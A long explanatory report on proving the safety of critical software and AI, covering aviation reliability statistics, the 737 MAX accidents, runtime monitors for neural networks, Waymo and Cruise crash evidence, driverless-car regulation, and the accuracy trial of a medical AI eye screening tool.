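By the 3/p rule, engineers would need to run a system for about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine, to show that it meets the target. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would still take 34 years, and any change to the software would restart the count.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument in detail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, used an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of the software that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

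They then asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. That is fast progress, but a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate below about 3 in a million billion. If the trend continued, the experimental program would get there after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. (It's a coincidence that this matches the figure above.)

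Speeding up tests saves time only if the system receives inputs slowly in normal use. Testing at ten inputs a second could show in 1.3 years that a program receiving one input a day meets the requirement. Flight controls already receive inputs at about that rate, so testing them this way would save little time.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same result by asking what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. For someone who starts with no opinion about the software, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing, after T hours without a failure, is

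T / (T + t)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failing, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running for a billion hours without failing. An observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the software even odds of another billion.

The bugs that survive testing are the hardest to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

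Computers have since become much faster and cheaper, so engineers can simulate far more flying. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that confidence in the results then depends on showing that the simulator behaves like the real aircraft and that the program checking the software's outputs can detect errors. A billion simulated hours provide little assurance if both programs rely on the same wrong assumption about how a sensor fails.

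### What engineers rely on instead

In practice, aircraft makers combine careful requirements, reviews, simple designs, redundancy and experience from earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence each of these can provide.

Simple designs and small changes between versions help, but nobody can measure how similar two programs are. For example, it isn't obvious whether success with an automatic landing system is good evidence that a new flight control system will be reliable.

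A company's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target, which is far too much doubt for a target of one in a billion.

Redundancy works well against parts wearing out, but two separately written programs can fail together. Besides the shared mistakes that worried the nuclear advisers, some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

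Aircraft in service can eventually accumulate the missing hours, but only after people have flown on them. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to reach 3 billion hours.

Engineers still disagree about what regulators should do. Some defend the current approach, arguing that since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators are right to ask for good practice instead. Others think that estimating probabilities for design mistakes wastes effort and invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that regulators should openly accept limited confidence, set a weaker target for a system's first years, or refuse to approve the system. They also complain that after 20 years the industry still had little hard evidence of how well its good practices work.

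That complaint is fair, but the safety record is also evidence. Airliners have flown with computerised controls for decades, and very few have crashed because of a programming error. This is a good reason to trust software built in the same way for similar jobs, but a much weaker reason to trust a new kind of software.

### Eight steps, and where they fail

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, summarise how engineers develop critical systems such as flight controls. For an autopilot, their eight steps look like this:

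1. Environment. The engineers describe the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how they fail, and the people who will use the system.
2. System requirements. They state what the autopilot must achieve, such as keeping the altitude within a certain range, without saying how.
3. Hazard analysis. They look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down when nobody has commanded it.
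4. Safety requirements. They set limits on failure rates and rules for the design, including that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Requirements validation. They check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A solution can create new hazards, as when a fire suppression system goes off by mistake, so they repeat the work until it settles.
6. System specification. They describe how the autopilot will work, and report any new hazard they notice on the way.
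7. Implementation and verification. They build the system and show that it meets the safety requirements.
8. Assurance case. They set out why all of this justifies the claim that the system is safe, and an authority decides whether it may enter service.

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7, even though verification usually relies on elementary methods, mostly code review, analysis and testing. They attribute all the failures to step 5, often together with the steps before it. They give no source for this sweeping claim, but their main example supports most of it.

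Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, one sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. A function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, as its requirements specified.

The worst mistakes were in the hazard analysis. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. A major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the rule against single faults doesn't apply to it. Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator but left out the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off, so the test was easier than the real emergency. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from 0.6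 to 2.5 degrees.

Poor verification did contribute to at least one modern accident, the first MAX crash, although the hazard analysis mattered far more. Boeing intended every MAX to warn its pilots if the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Verification should have caught the error, but Boeing's engineers noticed it only after deliveries had begun. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing warning among the factors that contributed to the crash.

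The case also shows how much a regulator's decision can depend on an assumption about people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had already ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

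### Why machine learning breaks the method

The eight steps depend on engineers being able to write down how a system should work and then check that it works that way. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, because engineers don't know in detail how a trained model reaches a particular result.

It is easy to write the requirement that a neural network find the runway in a camera image, but nobody can list which patterns of pixels are a runway in rain, in low sun or beside a similar-looking road. Developers use thousands of example images instead. These take the place of a specification, but they don't cover images that nobody thought to collect.

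The usual tests of code don't help much either. A network's program mostly multiplies and adds numbers and contains few decisions, so a handful of images could exercise all of its code. The network could therefore meet the coverage rule for level A even if it failed to recognise any runways.

That leaves testing the model from outside, with random inputs, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and checks of how small changes affect it. Bloomfield and Rushby say these tests give very low confidence. Developers of general-purpose models also can't properly carry out steps 1 to 5, because they don't know the environment or the hazards.

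### A simple monitor for a complex system

One solution is to put a simpler system in charge of the learned one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, or monitor, that checks the complex component's output while it runs. This makes sense when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Engineers then need strong assurance only for the monitor.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. It takes the position and speed of another aircraft and advises whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. The original version looks up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a drone's computer. Researchers trained a set of small neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes.

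A monitor for these networks could calculate where both aircraft would be over the next half minute if the drone followed the networks' advice. If the aircraft would come too close, or if the situation is outside the range the engineers tested, the monitor would reject the advice and use a simple avoidance rule. The monitor only does geometry, so engineers can write a precise specification for it and verify its code in the normal way.

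The numbers show why this is attractive. Suppose tests show that the networks give dangerous advice in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, which takes about 30,000 realistic trials. Suppose also that engineers are 99.9% sure that the monitor catches every dangerous case. In the remaining 0.1%, assume the worst, that the monitor never works at all. The chance that dangerous advice gets through is then at most

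0.001 × 0.0001 = 1 in 10 million encounters

This calculation already assumes that a flawed monitor misses everything, so the two components don't have to fail independently. But the networks must perform no worse in the cases where the monitor is flawed. A shared sensor could violate that condition, because a wrong position would mislead both components.

The monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down, but a drone can't stop in mid-air, and the avoidance rule might turn it towards a third aircraft. A monitor that takes over when nothing is wrong can be dangerous too. MCAS was a fairly simple automatic function that overrode the pilots because of one bad reading.

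ACAS Xu is also easier to assure than most uses of machine learning because, unlike a runway detector, it has a table that specifies the right answer. Engineers can compare the networks with the original table and keep part of it for situations where the two disagree.

### What regulators accept in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much the human hands over. EASA (2026) gives four levels:

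- Level 0: the AI collects and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1: the AI helps a person to perceive, analyse or decide.
- Level 2: the AI makes decisions or acts automatically while a person oversees it.
- Level 3: the AI operates with little or no human involvement in real time.

Europe's detailed rules for these levels are still unfinished. EASA published a proposal for AI trustworthiness in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal gives the industry technical guidance that follows the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Bailey (2025) explains in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

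Level 3 is further off. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers it for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The draft was open for comment until 12 August. EASA's guidance on levels 1 and 2, from March 2024, is advisory, not binding.

Early uses are likely to be modest. EASA expects gradual steps, such as support for human decisions and tools that find patterns in safety data. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists examples including spotting debris on runways, helping mechanics inspect aircraft, and detecting other traffic by camera.

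An applicant has to say what the AI is for, what conditions it will operate in and what people must not use it for. EASA also wants to know how the developer chose and labelled the data, whether the data represent real operations, and how the model copes with unfamiliar and abnormal inputs. After approval, the operator has to watch for declining performance. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, because people may trust the system too much or too little. It also says that a tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output.

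All of this is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem from 1993. EASA says that using AI must not lower safety expectations, yet good data and successful tests still can't show that a network fails less than once in a billion hours. Until someone finds a better way to show this, a critical function will need a monitor, a conventional backup or a pilot who can take over in practice.

The June draft would also give some credit for accidents that an AI prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online summary of the opening chapters, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea has some merit, since a camera system that spots traffic the pilots miss may save lives even if it sometimes fails. But the developer would have to show the benefit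 before most of the evidence exists, and as MCAS showed, a function can look helpful until someone examines how it fails.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly favours starting with lower-risk uses and building on existing aviation rules. It separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, so their test results soon go out of date. A joint US and European industry group, G-34/WG-114, has been working since 2019 on a common standard for machine learning in aircraft. DO-178C, the software standard that both authorities already accept, assumes that developers can trace each piece of code back to a written requirement.

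## Driverless taxis: the comparison with a human driver

A driverless taxi does a job that millions of people already do on the same streets, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. Developers and regulators can therefore compare the car with a human driver, rather than use a fixed limit like aviation's one failure in a billion hours. But the result depends heavily on which drivers, crashes and streets they choose for the comparison.

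Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It started as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund.)

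No US federal agency has to approve a driverless taxi before it carries passengers, though some states, including California, require permits. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can investigate after release and order a recall. Waymo mostly decides for itself whether a new version is safe enough.

### How Waymo approves a release

Industry standards and regulators define safety for these cars as "absence of unreasonable risk". This is close to the general definition of safety in ISO/IEC Guide 51, and it leaves open which risks are unreasonable. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, all of them at Waymo, describe how the company turns the phrase into a decision about each release. They use twelve acceptance criteria:

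| Group | Criterion | What Waymo measures | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Likelihood and worst plausible severity of each cause of a hazard | Risk targets, and completion of the analysis |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how bad the result would be | A scale of possibility and impact |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its check | A pass, or a separate risk assessment |
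| Crashes | Collision avoidance | Outcomes in conflicts that other road users start | A model of an attentive driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles by severity, from real driving and simulation | Human crash rates and earlier releases |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |
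| | High severity | Performance in situations that could injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up | Minimum coverage and proficiency |
| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that need recovery | Target rates |
| | Rules of the road | Test scores, and violations per mile or successes per encounter | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome | A decision on every relevant bug |
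| | Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | A risk scale, and deadlines for anything above "very low" |
| | Field safety | New problems in service | Risks that Waymo has already accepted |

The engineering criteria mostly check whether people have done the work properly, much as DO-178C does for aircraft software.

Waymo's crash criteria use two different human benchmarks. For collision avoidance, Waymo tests conflicts that someone else starts, such as a car running a red light, and compares the outcome with that of a modeled human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This is a demanding standard because real drivers are often impaired or looking elsewhere. For predicted collision risk, the benchmark comes from actual human crashes, including those of drunk and distracted drivers. A release could easily beat the average driver on crashes per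 mile and still do worse than the attentive driver when a cyclist swerves.

Impeded progress can be a safety problem. A car can avoid many crashes by stopping whenever it is unsure, but stopping on a fast road may cause a crash behind it.

Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one figure. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can currently do so for such different sources of harm, and that no single method covers them all with enough confidence. They seem right, because engineers can estimate the rate of minor collisions fairly well from millions of miles of driving, but any estimate of the chance that somebody hacks the fleet is close to a guess, and a combined figure would hide that uncertainty. The drawback is that there is no clear line between a pass and a fail. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single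 events have blocked entire deployments.

Each method has an owner who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to change them once the results are in.

The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on mileage, fewer miles in one city, or a gradual rollout with extra monitoring. These conditions protect against mistakes that nobody has found. A flaw that causes a serious crash once in 5 million miles would probably cause none in the first million, and the board could stop the rollout at that point if other warning signs appeared.

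A separate team writes the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. But all the review is internal, and the paper gives no numerical targets. It says that Waymo tracks any risk above "very low" but doesn't say how low that is. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will have to agree on what to measure, and then on minimum benchmarks. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* claims that no other company in the field has published this much detail, but an outsider can still check only that Waymo asks sensible questions, not whether the answers were good enough.

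### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, asked how many test miles it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/p rule, a tester who wants to be 95% confident that driverless cars' death rate is no higher needs them to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

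Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes far more driving. The tester would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test-driving alone to show how safe their cars are in terms of deaths.

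By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to RAND's figure, but the figure applies only if there were no deaths in those miles. A plan that allows for one death needs about 435 million miles. Waymo's total also combines miles driven by many software versions, in five areas with little or no snow. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately.

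A local comparison gives a better idea of how close the data are to showing a difference in fatal crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the IIHS study, reports 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At this rate, average drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study. Waymo had none, but average drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, average drivers would have had about six, and Waymo would need to have had at most one for the difference to be convincing.

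### The crash record so far

For less severe crashes there is much more to go on. Waymo gives these rates per million miles up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes, where average human drivers would have had 58. Allowing only for chance, a count this small is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers an earlier period of 56.7 million miles, reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%.

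Waymo built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the places where it operates. It left out freeways and vehicles other than passenger vehicles. It raised the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It also gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes. The comparison includes every crash, regardless of who caused it.

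The US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's crash rate counts its own vehicles, so the comparable US figure is 3.3. Comparing Waymo's rate with 1.9 makes the taxis look much worse than they are.

The allowance for unreported injuries doesn't change the conclusion. Without it, the benchmark for any reported injury would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Location matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who used the wider urban area and neither adjustment, got 1.27. Waymo did better than the human drivers in both comparisons, by 90% and 76%, but the human in Waymo's version crashes about five times as often. (The periods differ too.)

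The IIHS study is the most thorough outside check. Companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, so Teoh and colleagues read the reports and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified or might have qualified. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver:

| Worst injury | Waymo crashes | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
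|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.49) |
| Non-fatal | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Unknown | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.72 (0.34 to 1.50) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | No interval |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. It was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, but that was based on two crashes.

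Part of the advantage on injuries comes from empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all the US operators, finds that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. Empty cars can't explain the whole result, because crashes without any injury were also 63% less frequent, and Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car.

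The IIHS check also depends on Waymo for the mileage and the written accounts of its crashes. Jang gives a good reason to worry about the accounts. Jang used a language model to analyze the operators' reports and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answers matched in only 7, apparently because they reflected how the operators had described the crashes.

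Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. Waymo reports a study of 25 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared only with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either.

All of this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets where they operate. It doesn't apply to Waymo's competitors, which publish few or no mileage figures.

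### Slightly better or much better?

A second RAND study, from 2017, modelled a choice between releasing cars that are only marginally safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. According to Waymo's summary, releasing the cars early would prevent more harm.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose 1,000 people a year die on a region's roads, and driverless cars could replace every human driver at once. Today's cars would cut deaths by 10%, and the cars available in five years would cut them by 90%. Releasing today's cars now would save 100 lives a year, or 500 over the five years. If the better cars arrive on schedule either way, waiting for them saves no extra lives later to offset those 500 deaths.

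But suppose the early release causes a scandal that delays the better cars by a year. After six years, the early release would have saved 600 lives, and waiting would have saved 900. So the argument depends heavily on whether a bad start delays later progress. It has done so at individual companies, where Teoh and colleagues say two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the programmes involved. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise taxi dragged one in 2023.

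Many people want a much higher standard because the average driver is a poor benchmark. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a deployment safe, since the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite federal data in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of all miles, the fatal crash rate for sober drivers is about 40% below average. A taxi that is 10% safer than average would then be about one and a half times as dangerous as a sober driver, so it would be a bad choice for someone who would otherwise drive sober, though an excellent one for someone who would otherwise drive drunk.

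An average can also hide harm to particular groups. If 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die in a city each year, and driverless cars change those numbers to 50 and 30, total deaths fall by 20% but pedestrian deaths rise by half, and the pedestrians never chose to take part. HSE made a similar distinction when it set a risk limit ten times stricter for a nuclear plant's neighbours than for its workers.

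Waymo's figures don't show a shift like this. Its injury crashes are 93% below the benchmark for pedestrians, 86% below for cyclists and 82% below for motorcyclists. The IIHS sample had only three crashes with cyclists. That is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be well below or well above that of human drivers. Crashes involving smaller groups, such as children getting off a school bus, are too rare to appear in the data.

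### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. From August 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. In Austin, one drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on to clear the road. This resembles the 737 MAX accidents in that the software did what its designers wanted, but a requirement that was sensible in one situation created a hazard in another. Nobody was hurt in the school bus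 incidents.

Waymo finished updating the software in November 2025 and issued a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant said no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, as Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports. Tests of the driving software alone could never have caught this mistake, because the remote assistants are part of the system too. (Five other vehicles also passed the bus.)

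*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, schools had recorded 23 violations by Waymo cars in Austin and nine in Atlanta. Both districts asked Waymo to stay off the road during the school run. In November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

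These violations don't appear in the crash figures because no car hit anyone. They fall under Waymo's criterion on the rules of the road, but a release could probably have met a target for that criterion too. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If that means 3,000, the 32 recorded violations are roughly one in 2,000 encounters over the school year to that point. The true rate in the two cities was higher, since the cars also met buses elsewhere and the cameras may have missed some violations. A success rate of 99.9% could still look acceptable in a readiness review, but it would be hard to defend to the parents of the child in the road.

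### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

If the model is right, the car reacted very well. But the comparison assumes that the human driver would have been in the same situation at the same speed. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and a careful person might already have slowed down. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, especially at drop-off and pick-up times, and even an accurate benchmark of reactions to a sudden conflict can't be used to assess that.

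### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked and hit her. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A test that ends at impact would have missed the worst part of this accident. The designers had an obvious reason to get a damaged car out of traffic, but doing so was dangerous with somebody underneath. The hazard analysis needed to cover what the car does after a crash, including a crash that someone else caused.

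California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Monitoring after release provides very little assurance if the company controls the evidence and leaves out the important part.

There had also been statistical warnings. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, based on about three quarters of a million driverless miles for Cruise and about a million for Waymo. The sample is small, but the difference shows why we can't judge one company's safety by another's record.

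### The UN rules and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, including Britain, Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries like the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no direct effect until a country puts it into national law.

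Both require the manufacturer to present a safety case for the system and to have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and learning from incidents. Auditors check that these procedures exist and work. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities. Waymo already does much of this voluntarily, but its release process lacks the outside scrutiny that the audit provides.

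Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on responsibility. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a driverless taxi service also needs a licensed operator. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong without assigning blame. It is a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false information, which is relevant to what Cruise did. The penalties are heavier if the offence leads to a death or serious injury.

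The Act also addresses both sides of the argument about the average driver. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. A car that is safer than the average driver only because it is never drunk would meet the second aim but could fail the first.

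The UN rules also refer to a "competent and careful human driver", and how to apply that standard is still unsettled. British courts use nearly the same words to decide whether someone drove carelessly, but they judge one person's driving on one past occasion, whereas a regulator has to judge millions of future trips.

Driverless taxis can be compared with human drivers by crash rate, but nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, because no one records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo gives this as its reason for comparing its taxis with the average driver in its crash statistics.

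The other option is to model the careful driver in specific situations. An earlier UN regulation for automated lane-keeping, No. 157, includes a model driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and can brake at up to 0.774 g. Such a driver needs about 9.5 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour, and less than 5 metres from 10 miles an hour. The model covers how quickly a careful driver should react but not how fast to drive past a school, and in Santa Monica speed may have mattered more than reaction time.

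Regulators have to decide how many lapses a fleet may have. A person who drives past a stopped school bus has driven carelessly, even if they stopped correctly for the previous 1,999. If driverless cars are held to the same standard, a good overall record is no defence, and no large fleet will ever fully comply. If they aren't, someone has to choose an acceptable number of violations, and neither the UN rules nor the British Act sets one.

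## Medical AI: three tools and the evidence behind them

Medicine accepts risks that a nuclear regulator would not allow. A cancer drug that kills 1 patient in 100 can be worth giving if it saves 20 of the others. The patients who take the risk are also the ones who hope to benefit, unlike people who live near a reactor. Under US rules, a medical device likewise counts as safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks.

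The question about a medical AI tool is whether patients do better with it than without it. The alternative to a driverless taxi is a human driver, but the alternative to a medical tool might be a specialist, an overworked junior doctor or no examination at all. Developers often measure the tool's accuracy instead, which is easier.

### Counting mistakes in both directions

Suppose 100 people take a test for a disease and 20 of them have it. The test flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 90%. It clears 72 of the 80 healthy people, so its specificity is also 90%. The other 8 healthy people get a false alarm, so the test flags 26 people in total, and 18 of them (69%) have the disease.

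That last figure depends on how common the disease is. If only 2 people in 100 have it, the same test given to 1,000 people flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy. Only 16% of the people flagged are ill, although the test is as good as before.

Many tools produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold for an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which covers all thresholds. The AUC is the chance that a random sick patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

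A tool that saves a lot of work may be worth having even if it is no more accurate than the old method. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be, and this limit is called the margin. If the old method misses 100 cancers and the margin is 20%, the new one may miss up to 120 among the same number of women. A new method that misses 110 in the trial still doesn't pass, because chance could produce that result even if the method really misses 40% more. To pass, the whole confidence interval for the increase in missed cancers has to be below the margin.

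### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and more than 24,000 people in the US lose some of their vision this way each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The company IDx built a system called IDx-DR for ordinary clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether there is more than mild disease, without a doctor looking at the images.

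Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx's AI on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes before took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients, which expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing the AI's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm kept the software locked so that IDx couldn't change it midway.

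The trial's success depended on figures that the researchers had set beforehand:

| | Had to rule out | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% or lower | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% or lower | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. Based on the photographs, only one of the 25 patients it missed had sight-threatening disease.

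The system's estimated sensitivity was above the 85% target, but the interval starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could be somewhat below 85%. The paper's claim that the system exceeded the target therefore holds only for the estimate. The trial does show with confidence that sensitivity is above 75%, which was the formal test.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave input on these endpoints. It makes sense that the sensitivity target is higher, since a missed case can leave someone blind and a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary appointment. But Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the exact figures to regulatory requirements and the expected number of patients, not to an estimate of how many people would go blind at 80% or 90% sensitivity. The figures are partly a judgement, like HSE's limits for nuclear plants.

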